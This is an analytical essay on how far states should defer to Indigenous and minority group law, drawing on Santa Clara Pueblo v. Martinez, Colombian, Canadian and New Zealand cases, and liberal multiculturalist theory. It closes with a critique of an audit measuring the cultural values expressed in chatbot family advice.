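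The Martinez children grew up on the reservation, and the trial judge found that Audrey and others like her spoke the Pueblo's language, Tewa. But the children could not vote in the Pueblo's elections or hold secular office. If their mother died, they would have no right to remain on the reservation or inherit her home. After the family failed to persuade the tribe to change the rule, Julia and Audrey Martinez sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids a tribe to deny anyone "the equal protection of its laws".

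The lower courts disagreed about whether the rule was traditional. The trial judge accepted that it was recent but thought it reflected patriarchal values that still mattered in the Pueblo. The appeal court thought the rule was too new to be traditional and a poor test of who was culturally Santa Claran. The Pueblo's 1935 constitution (Santa Clara Pueblo, 2021) gives the appeal court some support, because it let the council accept children of mixed marriages without distinguishing between mothers and fathers, and naturalise spouses from other tribes.

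In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the Pueblo without deciding whether the ordinance was traditional or fair. It reasoned as follows:

1. Tribes governed themselves before the US Constitution existed, and nobody can sue them unless Congress has clearly allowed it. The 1968 Act does not.
2. The Act provides only one remedy in federal court, habeas corpus, which lets a person challenge detention by a tribe. Congress had considered wider remedies and dropped them after tribes objected.
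3. Lawsuits against tribal officials would weaken tribal forums and burden poor tribes with legal costs.
4. Many claims under the Act would depend on tradition and custom, which tribal forums may be better able to judge.

Martinez still had a right to equal treatment, but only Santa Clara Pueblo could enforce it. The council, which had passed the ordinance, also held judicial power. Under the Pueblo's constitution, the council hears both sides, retires to a private place and votes. Its members probably understood the Pueblo's traditions better than a federal judge, but they would also have been judging their own rule.

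Critics accused the federal government of abandoning Indian women in the name of culture. Berger (2004), in *Indian Policy and the Imagined Indian Woman*, discusses the legal scholar Judith Resnik's view that tribal sovereignty was easy to support in this case because the rule resembled the federal government's own treatment of women. Berger thinks the case was particularly hard. American officials had often used the supposed oppression of Indian women to justify interfering with tribes, so a ruling against the Pueblo would have had an ugly history behind it too. *40 Years of the Indian Civil Rights Act*, a chapter of reflections by Indigenous women, presents the case as a conflict between a people's collective political right and individual rights.

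The Pueblo itself eventually changed the rule. In 2012, its members voted overwhelmingly for a change (*Santa Clara Pueblo votes to change membership rule*, 2012), and the council repealed the ordinance on 18 December 2014 (Santa Clara Pueblo, *Title 4 Tribal Membership Chapters 25 26*, 2025). The replacement provisions listed in Santa Clara Pueblo's *Title 4 Tribal Membership Table of Contents* (2025) refer to people with one member parent and do not mention that parent's sex. People born before the repeal follow a separate interim procedure. Applicants must now supply documents on the membership of "either parent" (Santa Clara Pueblo, *Tribal Enrollment Code*, 2026).

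Like the Valoyi in Shilubana, the Pueblo showed that a community can reform its own law. But the reform came 36 years after the judgment, when a child born in the 1940s would have been about seventy. A federal order might have changed the rule sooner, or it might have made the rule a symbol of independence that was harder to give up.

The 1978 judgment is also much better known than the repeal, so an AI adviser could easily give a Santa Clara woman the old rule. A tool that the Pueblo ran, or supplied with its current code, would be less likely to make that mistake.

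### Colombia's minimum limits

Article 246 of Colombia's constitution allows Indigenous authorities to judge cases in their territory by their own norms and procedures, as long as these do not conflict with the constitution and the laws. In *Sentencia T‑349/96* (1996), the Constitutional Court rejected a literal reading of this condition, because if any statute could override any custom, recognition of cultural diversity would be mere rhetoric.

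The case concerned Ovidio González Wasorna, a member of the Embera-Chamí people. In 1994 his community detained him over a killing, but he escaped and gave himself up to state prosecutors. The community's council sentenced him in his absence to eight years in prison, which a general assembly later raised to twenty.

The judges held that the state may restrict Indigenous autonomy only to protect a more important interest, and only by the means that restrict it least. When the accused, the victim and the events all belong to one community, they recognised four limits:

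1. The authorities must respect the right to life.
2. They may not enslave anyone.
3. They may not torture anyone.
4. They must follow the community's existing rules on procedure, offences and penalties, so that people can foresee what may happen to them.

The judges chose the first three because they believed that different cultures agree on them and because human rights treaties do not let governments suspend them, even in war. The fourth came from Article 246 itself, since a community can judge by its own norms only if it has some. The fourth lets communities change their rules but prevents authorities from inventing a penalty for one person.

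Embera-Chamí custom punished killing with three to eight years of forced labour by day and confinement in the stocks at night. The judges accepted the stocks, which they considered neither disproportionate nor physically harmful. But they set aside the twenty-year sentence, because González could not have foreseen that his community would have him serve its sentence in an outside prison. They gave the community thirty days to choose between holding a new trial with a traditional penalty and leaving the case to the state courts.

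This remedy respects the community's authority, but parts of the reasoning are less convincing. The judges treated González's relatives as a substitute for a defence because Embera-Chamí trials aim at peace between families. But according to the judgment, nobody at the assembly spoke up for him. A person who has fallen out with both the community and his family has little protection under this system.

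The judges also learned the custom from a study by two anthropologists, and their judgment is not entirely clear about the penalty for killing while drunk. One passage gives five years and a later one gives three, so an AI could quote either accurately and still mislead someone.

The four limits do not include equality. The same study describes a rule under which a man who kills the husband of a woman he loves receives six years, and she receives three for provoking him. Nobody had asked the judges about that rule, and none of the four limits clearly forbids it or would clearly help a widow whose in-laws took her field. The Corte Constitucional's later wording, in *C-463/14* (2014), is wider because it adds fundamental rights, as a minimum for living together, to the hard core of human rights and the requirement of legality. That gives women and dissenters more to rely on, but it also gives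 state judges more reasons to overrule a community.

### Sixty lashes

The Corte Constitucional applied the four limits to a harder case in *Sentencia Número T-523/97* (1997). Guerrillas had murdered the mayor of Jambaló, in the territory of the Páez people. The Páez authorities accused Francisco Gembuel, a prominent political leader, of contributing to the murder by denouncing the mayor to the guerrillas. An assembly sentenced him to sixty lashes, expulsion from the territory and loss of his political rights. His relatives and some townspeople caused such a disturbance that the governor postponed the whipping.

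Two lower courts ruled for Gembuel. The first called the whipping torture, and the second found that it violated human dignity. Both objected that he had not been allowed a lawyer. The Corte Constitucional disagreed. The Páez had inherited the whip from the Spanish, but to them it represents lightning, which purifies the offender and restores harmony. The lashes would fall on the calves of a standing, fully clothed adult, and the judges thought the pain too slight to count as torture.

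The Colombian judges also had to deal with Tyrer, in which the European Court of Human Rights had found it degrading to birch a fifteen-year-old boy on the Isle of Man. They pointed out that the boy had to undress and bend over a table, and that his society saw the beating as humiliating, whereas the Páez saw their own punishment as a way for the offender to regain his place in the community.

The physical treatment does differ, but the argument about Gembuel regaining his place is much weaker here, because the same assembly had expelled him. The judges dealt with the expulsion separately. They read the constitution's ban on exile as covering only exile from Colombia, and Gembuel had to leave only Páez land.

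They held that Gembuel could have a defender from the community who knew its language and customs, and that the Páez did not have to admit an outside lawyer. This protects Páez procedure from lawyers who would change it. The rule is harder to defend when the accused says, as Gembuel did, that his political opponents are running the investigation.

Gembuel also tried to leave the group. He first testified that he was a member, but a few weeks later he testified that he no longer had any interest in the territory. The judges accepted that an Indigenous person may leave a community, but not just when its authorities want to hold that person responsible. Otherwise no Indigenous court could try anyone who preferred a state judge. This rule makes more sense for crimes than for family disputes, where it could trap a woman who has no reason to leave until her relatives bring a case against her.

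Colombian courts now use four criteria to decide whether a case belongs to Indigenous jurisdiction, according to a 2012 judgment summarized by the Rama Judicial, the country's judicial branch. They look at who the person is, where the events happened, what interest is at stake and whether the community has institutions that can handle the case. A decision within that jurisdiction has the same force as an ordinary judgment.

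### Dickson and the residency rule

Canada's Supreme Court has taken a different approach, applying individual rights but sometimes allowing a collective right to override them. Cindy Dickson, a member of the self-governing Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation in Yukon, wanted to stand for its council. Mondaq's *A New Framework for Section 25 of the Charter* explains that the nation's constitution required councillors to live on its traditional territory or move there within 14 days of their election. Dickson lived in Whitehorse, hundreds of kilometres away, where her son could get medical care that was not available on the nation's territory.

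She relied on the right to equality in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The nation relied on section 25, under which Charter rights must not "abrogate or derogate from" the rights of Aboriginal peoples, as Blakes' *Quilting Canada's Patchwork Rights* quotes it. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Dickson v. Vuntut Gwitchin First Nation* (2024), four of the seven judges reasoned in these steps:

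1. The Charter applies to the First Nation's government.
2. The residency rule treats members who live elsewhere unequally, so it appears to breach Dickson's right.
3. The nation must show that the rule protects an Indigenous difference, meaning something connected with its distinct culture, territory, self-government or treaties. It did, because the rule keeps leaders connected to the land.
4. If the individual and collective rights cannot be reconciled, the collective right prevails.

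Of the remaining three judges, Justice Rowe thought the Charter did not apply at all. Justices Martin and O'Bonsawin thought that it did, and that section 25 should not protect an Indigenous government against its own members. They would have ruled for Dickson. O'Bonsawin is the first Indigenous judge on the Court, and her opinion is a reason not to assume that Indigenous people will always favour the collective side.

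Buhler, Conroy and colleagues, in *SCC upholds self-governing First Nation’s residency requirement for elected councillors*, describe the result as giving collective rights primacy over individual ones. That is true only once a nation has satisfied state judges on the third step. The judges decide whether a rule matters enough to the nation's identity to deserve protection, though they do not write the nation's law. The majority also left room for limits on the collective right, including the constitution's guarantees of equality between men and women, so a membership rule like Santa Clara's might fare worse than a residency rule.

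### Tikanga in New Zealand's common law

The arrangements so far mostly concern members of an Indigenous people. In Ellis v R (2022), New Zealand's Supreme Court considered tikanga, Māori customary law, in the case of a man who was not Māori.

In 1993, a jury convicted Peter Ellis, a childcare worker in Christchurch, of sexually abusing children. He died in 2019, before the Court could hear his final appeal, and an appeal normally ends when the appellant dies. The judges asked whether tikanga was relevant, because in tikanga a person's mana, or standing, survives death and still matters to the family. Lawyers for both sides held a meeting with tikanga experts, and the Court attached the experts' statement to its reasons. The complainants had mana too, so tikanga did not support only one side.

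The judges voted three to two to let the appeal continue, and in 2022 the Court quashed the convictions because of problems with the evidence at trial. All five judges agreed that tikanga has a place in developing the common law where relevant. The majority also dropped a colonial test under which judges had recognised a Māori custom only if they found it reasonable.

The Court went further in Smith v Fonterra (2024), when it allowed a Māori climate campaigner to take seven companies to trial and said the trial court would have to consider tikanga when deciding what counts as harm. But tikanga can be relevant without being decisive. In Takamore v Clarke (2012), a man's Māori relatives had taken his body home for burial against his partner's wishes. The Court held that, as his executor, she had the right to decide, though she had to take tikanga into account.

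The judges in Ellis said that tikanga exists independently of the courts, and that courts should not damage it by using it. The Law Commission raised similar concerns in *He Poutama* (2023), its study of how tikanga and state law interact. Asking recognised experts lowers the risk of error. But the experts' statement in Ellis concerned one criminal appeal, and the elders of a family arguing over a burial may explain mana differently.

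## How much deference does a group's law deserve?

In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court left Santa Clara Pueblo free to keep a membership rule that penalised women, but not men, for marrying outside the Pueblo. The ruling settled who could decide on the rule, but not whether anyone should defer to it. Political theorists have argued about such rules since the late 1980s.

Liberals mostly agree that minorities may preserve their cultures, but disagree about the conditions. Parekh's *Varied Moral World* arranges their positions by how much they require of the group. Some liberals ask only for basic civility, which rules out murder and incitement against outsiders. Chandran Kukathas adds that dissenting members must be free to leave. Will Kymlicka goes further and asks the group to respect its members' liberties and treat the sexes equally. These liberals disagree mainly about internal minorities,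 the members whom a group's own norms may disadvantage.

### Protection from outsiders

The defence of minority rights in the 1970s and 1980s was mostly communitarian, as Kymlicka recalls in *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism*, meaning that it started from the value of the community. Kymlicka, a Canadian philosopher, started from the individual. His argument, in books of 1989 and 1995, runs roughly as follows:

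1. People should be free to choose how to live, and to change their minds later.
2. To choose, they need options that mean something to them, and they get these from their own culture.
3. A minority can lose its culture because the majority outvotes and outbids it, which puts its members at an unfair disadvantage.
4. Special rights can therefore be a matter of equality. A people may, for example, stop outsiders from buying up its land.
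5. A group that stops its own members from questioning its traditions destroys the freedom that justified those rights.

Kymlicka calls the rights in the fourth step "external protections" and the practices in the fifth step "internal restrictions". He writes that external protections "are clearly justified" within a liberal egalitarian theory (quoted in *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered*), but that internal restrictions, with rare exceptions, are not.

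On this view, Santa Clara Pueblo may govern itself and keep its land, but its membership rule is unjust because it discriminates between members by sex. Kymlicka also held in the 1995 book that nobody should force liberal rules on Indigenous peoples and other nations whose lands a state had conquered. By that reasoning, a federal judge should not have struck down the rule for Julia Martinez, though outsiders may criticise it and support members who want to change it.

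There is a good reason for the exemption, because a state that took a people's land by force is in a poor position to lecture them on equality. But this is a reason to distrust federal judges, and it doesn't help the Martinez children, who had no part in the conquest and were harmed by the exemption.

A rule that protects a group from outsiders can also restrict its own members. Halley points out in *Culture Constrains* that where a tribe holds its land in common, members have no land of their own to sell, which makes it harder for them to leave. Common ownership, which keeps outsiders off the land, therefore also keeps poorer members from moving away.

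Monique Deveaux raises the deeper objection that protecting cultures because they help people live autonomously protects only those that are already liberal. An elder might fairly reply that he never agreed to have his people's law judged by how easily his grandchildren can reject it.

Kymlicka answers that what is just and who may impose it are separate questions. Liberals have to judge by some standard, as the elder does, but they can call a group's rule unjust without imposing their own. This answer works for the Pueblo but less well for immigrant groups, which Kymlicka expects to live under liberal law, and the elder of such a group has the same complaint. Kymlicka later agreed with critics that the 1989 book did a poor job of combining an inquiry into the foundations of liberalism with an applied theory of minority rights. Someone could accept much of the applied theory without believing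 that autonomy is the point of every good life.

### What the law does not see at home

Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, accepts Kymlicka's reasons for valuing culture but uses them to argue against his conclusion. If culture matters because it gives people self-respect and the capacity to choose, then a girl's place within her culture matters at least as much as the culture's survival. A girl who learns from infancy that she counts for less than her brothers may gain little self-respect or capacity to choose.

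Most of that learning happens in the household. A group can let women vote and hold office, and so seem to meet Kymlicka's standard for a liberal group, while fathers decide whom their daughters marry and when they leave school. Okin thought that virtually no culture, majority or minority, would pass the test of equal treatment if it covered private life. She also pointed out that religious and cultural minorities often most want to control the laws on marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance, so deference to the group affects women more than men.

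Okin's evidence is uneven. She relied partly on Sebastian Poulter's survey of minority customs and English law. The vast majority of claims in the survey concerned practices such as forced marriage and unequal divorce, though a few, such as the exemption of Sikh men from helmet laws, had nothing to do with gender. Nearly all the court cases began with a complaint from a woman or girl, which shows that some women want the state's help. But people who are content with a custom rarely sue over it, so the cases can't show how much of a culture consists of controlling women. Laurie Olsen's study of a Californian high school is better evidence of ordinary life. Young immigrant men there tended to feel they could choose between two cultures, while the young women felt they had to navigate between them, which was very hard on them. Most of the girls still valued their cultural roots highly.

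Okin did not conclude that states should abolish patriarchal cultures. She preferred that they help such cultures to change, and she wanted women, above all young women, fully represented whenever a state negotiates rights with a group. She gave three reasons why older women are less likely to press for change:

- It is hard to question rules that have shaped one's whole life.
- Having lived under the rules, a woman may feel a need to impose them on younger women.
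- Her standing in the group depends partly on having raised her children to follow them.

On Okin's view, nobody should have confirmed the Santa Clara council's power over membership without hearing from women who had married outside the Pueblo and girls who might later do so. If they objected, Okin would have required weighty reasons to keep deferring to the council. She accepted that the need to protect a language, or racism against the group, could be such a reason, and the Pueblo could cite both.

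Okin's point about age doesn't fit the case well. Julia Martinez, who married in 1941, was suing the Pueblo alongside her daughter in the 1970s. Explaining older women's views before hearing them is also risky. A grandmother who defended the rule might have come to accept her own subordination, as Okin would suspect, or she might have worried about how many families the Pueblo's land could support. A listener could find out which only by talking with her, and Okin's three reasons give the listener an excuse not to.

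### The freedom to leave

Kukathas (1992), in *Are there any Cultural Rights?*, asks much less of groups than Kymlicka or Okin does. The argument has four steps:

1. What counts in the end is how the lives of individuals go, so groups have no special rights of their own.
2. People can live well without being autonomous, and many communities don't value individual choice.
3. A community has authority over its members because they acquiesce in its way of life.
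4. The state should therefore neither subsidise a community nor reform it, as long as anyone who stops acquiescing can leave.

In a later book, Kukathas described the resulting society as an "archipelago of different communities operating in a sea of mutual toleration" (quoted in Shachar 2008, *Privatizing Diversity*).

For example, if a young woman in an immigrant community is forced to marry and appeals to the state, Kukathas would have the state annul the marriage because she entered it under duress. If she does not appeal, nobody would intervene. Okin objected that this lets parents coerce their daughters whenever they can get away with it, and that a family has many ways to keep a daughter from appealing.

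By Kukathas's argument, the federal government should not intervene in Santa Clara. Julia Martinez was free to leave the Pueblo. But her children wanted the Pueblo to accept them as members, and a right of exit is useless to people whom a group has excluded. Kukathas could answer that freedom of association includes the freedom to choose one's associates, but that is harder to accept for children who grew up on the reservation than it would be for strangers.

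Even people who want to leave a group can lose everything they have by going. In Hofer v. Hofer (1970), a Manitoba colony of Hutterites, a religious community that owns all its property in common, had expelled several members after they joined another church. The expelled members asked for a share of the assets they had spent years building up, but a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the colony owed them nothing. Alice in Kitgum would be in much the same position if she left her husband's clan without a claim to the field.

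The Canadian legal scholar Ayelet Shachar calls this a "cruel choice" in a passage of *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) that Thompson and Sandberg discuss in their chapter on the book, also titled *Multicultural Jurisdictions*. A member must accept all of the group's practices, including those that violate her rights as a citizen, or somehow leave, so the whole burden of the conflict falls on her. The political theorist Anne Phillips adds that people who defend exit do not attach "enough significance to cultural belonging". A woman may want both her rights and her community, but leaving secures only her rights.

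Kukathas replies that a choice can require a large sacrifice and still be free, as when someone resigns from a well-paid job. Some loss is also unavoidable. Jacob Levy, whom Thompson and Sandberg quote, argues that a culture people could leave without losing anything would not be a culture at all. To make leaving painless, a state would have to rearrange the property, schooling and friendships of every group in the country.

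This shows that people can't leave a group without losing something. It does not justify the third step of the argument, in which members' acquiescence gives the community its authority. If a widow stays because she would otherwise lose her home, we can't tell from her staying whether she accepts the rules. If members could take a share of the property when they left, staying would be better evidence that they accept the rules, but for the Hutterites this would also break up the common ownership that their religion requires.

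### Dividing a divorce between two authorities

Shachar's own proposal, transformative accommodation, is meant to spare people the choice between their group and their rights. According to Thompson and Sandberg, it assumes that people belong to a group and a state at once, that both have legitimate interests in the rules those people live by, that each changes in response to the other, and that each wants to keep the support of the people they share. Shachar concludes that neither the group nor the state should have complete control of a dispute. They should divide it into parts, with fixed points at which a member who gets no remedy from one can turn to the other.

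Divorce divides fairly naturally into marital status and property. Suppose an observant Jewish couple in Canada own a home worth $400,000, and the law entitles each of them to half:

1. A rabbinical court deals with status. In Jewish law the marriage ends when the husband gives his wife a document called a *get*, and until then she cannot remarry within the faith. No civil judge can issue one.
2. A civil court deals with property and awards each spouse $200,000. The rabbis have no say in this.
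3. If the husband withholds the *get* and the rabbis cannot move him, the wife reaches a switching point. She can ask the civil court for a remedy within its own powers, such as damages.
4. Rabbis who see women taking this route have a reason to look for a solution in Jewish law, so that members do not have to go elsewhere.

Shachar does not want members to opt out "at the slightest opportunity", so the initial division of authority between the group and the state binds them unless it fails. Indian courts divided authority in roughly the same way. They left the validity of a Muslim divorce to personal law but let a divorced wife, such as Shah Bano, claim maintenance under a general statute.

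A real case resembles the example. Stephanie Bruker and Jessel Marcovitz signed a divorce settlement in which both promised to appear before a rabbinical court to obtain a *get*. Shachar recounts that Marcovitz took the civil divorce and then refused to appear for fifteen years. Bruker was single under civil law but still married under Jewish law, which Shachar calls a "split status". After nine years she sued for breach of contract, and the trial judge awarded her $47,500. The Quebec Court of Appeal reversed the award because it considered the obligation religious in substance. In 2007 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Bruker and made Marcovitz pay damages for breaking his promise. It did not order him to appear before the rabbis, which would have raised a much harder question about his freedom of religion.

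This arrangement is weakest before either court rules. In the example, the husband can offer to give the *get* at once if his wife accepts $120,000 for her half of the home. She then loses $80,000 in a negotiation she conducts alone, even though the property law hasn't changed and no rabbi has treated her unfairly. If she holds out and later wins damages on the scale of Bruker's, he may still think the attempt was worth making. Thompson and Sandberg raise the related objection that a right to opt out has most of the defects of a right to exit. A woman whose relatives would never forgive her for going to a civil court cannot use the switching point. They also cite Phillips's complaint that Shachar has a "rational actor view of the world", in which group and state compete for members like firms in a market.

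Shachar offers a partial answer. She would let religious and state law interact only "so long as the baseline of citizenship-guaranteed rights remains firmly in place", and she prefers safeguards that apply in advance to a judge's review years later. Canada's Divorce Act already contains one. A court can refuse to hear the claims of a spouse who obstructs the other's religious remarriage, such as a husband who withholds the *get*. This gives the wife something to bargain with while the money is still in dispute, but only if the couple are in a civil court. It does not protect a wife whose relatives have steered her entirely into a private tribunal. Thompson and Sandberg would have courts examine the whole relationship, including pressure from family and community, before upholding a settlement. This would catch more bad bargains, but it would also leave couples less sure that a settlement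 will stand.

At Santa Clara, Shachar's method would let the council decide who counts as a member for voting, office and ceremony, and let another authority decide whether the Martinez children could stay in their mother's house after her death. But the house stands on the Pueblo's land, so whoever decides who may live there also decides, to a large extent, who belongs to the community. The Pueblo and the United States also would not compete for members' loyalty as equals. *Of Native Americans and Tribal Members* describes the lives of native peoples in the United States as unusually entwined with law, and much of that law came from a government that wanted to weaken their nations. For these reasons, the method works better for divorce than for membership of a people.

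### Whose version of the culture?

The arguments so far mostly treat "the group" as having a single law, which outsiders should respect or restrain. Phillips, in *Multiculturalism without Culture* (2007), and the philosopher Uma Narayan, in *Dislocating Cultures* (1997), reject that starting point. They argue that the members of any culture disagree about its norms, and that outsiders usually hear from the members with the most authority. Deferring to "the culture" therefore often means deferring to those members, and people who condemn it have often believed their account too.

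In her best-known example, Narayan observes that Americans tend to attribute dowry murders in India to Indian culture, but don't cite American culture when husbands and boyfriends kill American women, a problem she found to be of similar size relative to the population. She also traced how debates among British officials and Indian elites turned sati, the burning of widows, into a symbol of Indian tradition, even though most Indian communities had never practiced it.

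Bhabha observes in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow* that liberal critics and patriarchal elders both picture minorities as keepers of a fixed tradition. The elders' authority depends on that picture. Phillips also worries that talk about minority cultures has come to deny that their members can think and act for themselves. A Muslim woman may have her own reasons for going to a religious tribunal, and she does not stop being Muslim if she rejects one.

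Santa Clara fits this account well. *The Political Process of Factionalism and Self-Governance at Santa Clara Pueblo (2005)* describes "a divided community seeking to find unity", where conflict between factions often led to legal reform. Phillips and Narayan would treat Julia Martinez as a Santa Claran with a view about Santa Clara's law, whereas much of the commentary presented her as an individual opposing a culture. They would ask which members had opposed the rule and whether those members had any real chance to change it. The members' vote to change the rule in 2012 suggests that the council's decision in 1939 had not permanently settled the Pueblo's view.

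This approach is less helpful when someone has to decide. After hearing every faction, an official must still say whether Audrey Martinez is a member. Disagreement doesn't mean the group has no law, just as Canada still had a law of contract when its judges disagreed about Bruker's settlement at every level. Disagreement within a group is a reason to treat its current rule as open to change and to protect the people trying to change it. The approach also suits an adviser better than a judge, because an adviser can describe the disagreement and leave the decision to the person who has to live with it.

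### Three questions about one norm

Kymlicka, Okin and Kukathas disagree about what a state should do with a norm, and they mostly take its content as given. The designer of an AI system cannot, because a user's question about custom may concern any of three things. One is whether the norm exists, meaning that members of the community treat it as binding. Another is whether a state court would enforce it. The last is whether it is just. The answers often differ:

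| Norm | Do members treat it as binding? | Would a state court give effect to it? | Is it just? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara's membership rule in 1978 | The council applied it, though some members objected | Federal judges let it stand | Kymlicka and Okin would say no; Kukathas would leave that to the Pueblo |
| A Jewish marriage ends only when the husband gives a *get* | Yes, among observant Jews | A Canadian court will not issue a *get*, but may award damages for a broken promise to seek one | It gives husbands a power that wives lack, though many wives still want a valid *get* |
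| A divorced sister may return to the family house in a South African township | In many families | Perhaps not, if her brother holds the title | It gives her a home that the law of ownership may deny her |

Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Members' accounts help show whether a norm exists, and current statutes and judgments help show whether a court would enforce it. Whether the norm is just has to be argued, and no amount of information about the Pueblo would settle the disagreement between Okin and Kukathas.

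The Quebec Court of Appeal treated two of these questions as one when it reasoned that Marcovitz's promise had no force in a civil court because it was religious. An AI adviser could make the same mistake in reverse by treating a norm that no court will enforce as though it did not exist. It would then tell the divorced sister that she has no place in the house, when her brother might have let her in if she had asked.

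Confusing whether a custom exists with whether it is just can do as much harm. A model trained to favour equality might describe the custom as kinder to widows than it is, and Alice would then go into a clan meeting unprepared for what her in-laws will say.

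## Whose values do chatbots express in family advice?

A language model can describe a custom accurately and still steer the user toward one choice. If a woman writes that her family has found her a husband and she feels nothing for him, any advice has to weigh her feelings against her family's wishes. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to measure how models balance the two, and whether that balance changes when the user names a country.

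### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash early that year on ten family, work and health dilemmas. One was the arranged match. In others, a husband wanted his new wife to give up her career, an eldest child had a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home, and a family forbade a relative with severe anxiety to see a therapist. Each prompt ended by asking what the user should do.

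Four versions of each prompt separated the effect of language from the effect of country:

1. English, with no country named.
2. The user's own language, with no country named.
3. The user's own language, with a sentence such as "I am from India".
4. English, with the same sentence.

American users got only the first version, which gave 30 answers across the three models. Users from nine other countries got the other three versions, which gave 810 more, for a total of 840. (The abstract counts seven languages, but the list of countries comes to nine.)

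Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings and compared them with what people in each country had told the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey, between 2017 and 2022. The survey's questions use different scales, so the audit converts each country's average to the same range:

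converted score = 1 + 4 × (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is the country's average answer, and min and max are the lowest and highest answers the question allows. The gap is the rating of the advice minus the converted score, so a positive gap means the advice was more individualist than the country's survey answers. In the audit's example, advice to an Indian woman about her career rates 3.9 and India's converted score is 2.08, so the gap is +1.82. However, the audit's appendix gives India's score on that question as 1.00, which would make the gap +2.90. The 2.08 is India's average over all five survey questions the audit uses.

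The average gap between the models' answers and the survey scores was +0.76. GPT-5.4 (+0.92) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (+0.89) had similar gaps, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had a smaller one (+0.46). The widest gaps by topic were on women's careers after marriage (+1.85), arranged marriage (+1.78) and unhappy marriage (+1.44). The pattern reversed at work, where the models' answers on whether to challenge a manager's bad decision were slightly more deferential than the survey scores (−0.26).

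Jeripity Venkata reports the largest gaps for Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82), and a negative gap only for Japan (−0.43). Averaging the scores in the audit's appendices gives nearly the same figures for those three countries but a different ranking:

| Country | Survey score | Rating of the advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 2.05 | 3.91 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 2.76 | 3.96 | +1.19 |
| China | 2.50 | 3.65 | +1.16 |
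| Brazil | 3.24 | 4.13 | +0.89 |
| India | 2.22 | 3.04 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 3.51 | 4.22 | +0.70 |
| United States | 3.58 | 4.23 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.34 | 3.87 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.52 | 3.69 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 4.11 | 3.68 | −0.43 |

India comes fifth, and the advice to Indian users was the closest to balanced. Nigeria stands out, but partly because of the design. The questions from Nigerian users were in English in all three versions, so the version without a country did not show that the user was Nigerian. Those answers rated 4.17, almost the same as the American ones, and the rating fell to about 3.8 when the user mentioned Nigeria. The test is still realistic, since many Nigerians probably type questions in English without saying where they live.

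### The survey questions behind the gaps

IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), a catalogue entry listing the survey's questions as asked in Japan, shows that the audit assigns four of its five question numbers to the wrong topics. This is a serious problem because the gaps depend on the survey scores.

| Question | The audit's label | What the survey asked about | Dilemmas compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
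| Q6 | Religion | The importance of religion in life | Therapy; missing a religious event |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women | Moving abroad; reporting a relative |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad | Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage |
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Leaving a degree; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor |
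| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | A woman's career after marriage |

The survey's question on divorce is Q185.

The audit's scores suggest that it used the wrong data, rather than only printing the wrong question numbers. If the Q45 scores measured acceptance of divorce, Indians (2.39) would be more accepting than Germans (2.35) or Americans (2.10), which is hard to believe. The scores make more sense as views on authority. In Japan, which has the top score, 1,091 of the 1,342 people who answered Q45 said that greater respect for authority would be a bad thing, according to IHSN. Those answers convert to a score of about 4.59, but the audit gives Japan 5.00, which would require every respondent to choose "bad". Jeripity Venkata probably scaled the scores to the highest and lowest country scores instead of the ends of the answer scale, which exaggerates the differences between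 countries.

The +1.78 figure for arranged marriage appears to come from comparing marriage advice with opinions about authority, and the +1.85 figure for women's careers from comparing career advice with trust in universities. Neither figure measures how far the models are from local opinion on marriage. Even a real question about divorce would be a poor substitute for one about arranged marriage, because someone can be glad that her parents chose her husband and also think unhappy couples should separate.

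The Japanese result is also weaker than it first appears. Jeripity Venkata interprets it as a sign that the models reflect an outdated picture of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded, and found that it persisted without the marriage and gender dilemmas. But the advice to Japanese users (3.68) was about as individualist as the advice to Mexican (3.69) or Chinese (3.65) users. Japan's gap is negative because its survey score is so high, and that score comes largely from low religiosity and a dislike of authority, which people can combine with a sense of duty to look after their parents.

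The ratings of the advice do not depend on the survey, so its problems do not affect them. DeepSeek-V3 also rated how strongly each answer stressed personal autonomy, giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 4.62 out of 5, GPT-5.4 4.64 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.37. But the two judges agreed only moderately on individualism (r = 0.575), with one judge's ratings accounting for about a third of the variation in the other's. The judges also knew which country the user came from, so they may have rated similar answers differently, and nobody from any of the ten countries checked the ratings. The audit is reasonable evidence that these three models favoured personal choice in family matters, but very weak evidence of how far their advice differs from what Nigerians or Indians think.

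### Should advice match the national average?

Even if every survey question had been the right one, the audit's measure could count advice against seeing a therapist as a perfect match with Nigerian values. In the therapy dilemma, the user has had severe anxiety for almost a year and writes of genuinely needing help. A doctor has recommended a therapist, but the family says that going would bring shame. Nigeria's score for this dilemma is 1.09, so an answer would need almost the most collectivist rating possible to match it. Such an answer would presumably tell the user to obey the family and stay away from the therapist.

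In most of the ten dilemmas, the user has stated or strongly hinted at what they want, and their family or community wants something else. The dilemmas are designed to make the user a dissenter, while a national average consists mainly of other people's opinions, including those of people like the user's relatives. An adviser that matched its answers to the average would tend to side with the family against the user. Phillips and Narayan made the same complaint about outsiders who defer to "the culture" and end up deferring to whoever speaks for it. Jeripity Venkata concedes part of this, noting that the audit measures how models behave and not what users in each country want.

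An average can also be an opinion that nobody holds. If half the people in a country would leave the choice of a spouse entirely to the parents (1) and the other half would leave it entirely to the couple (5), the average is 3.

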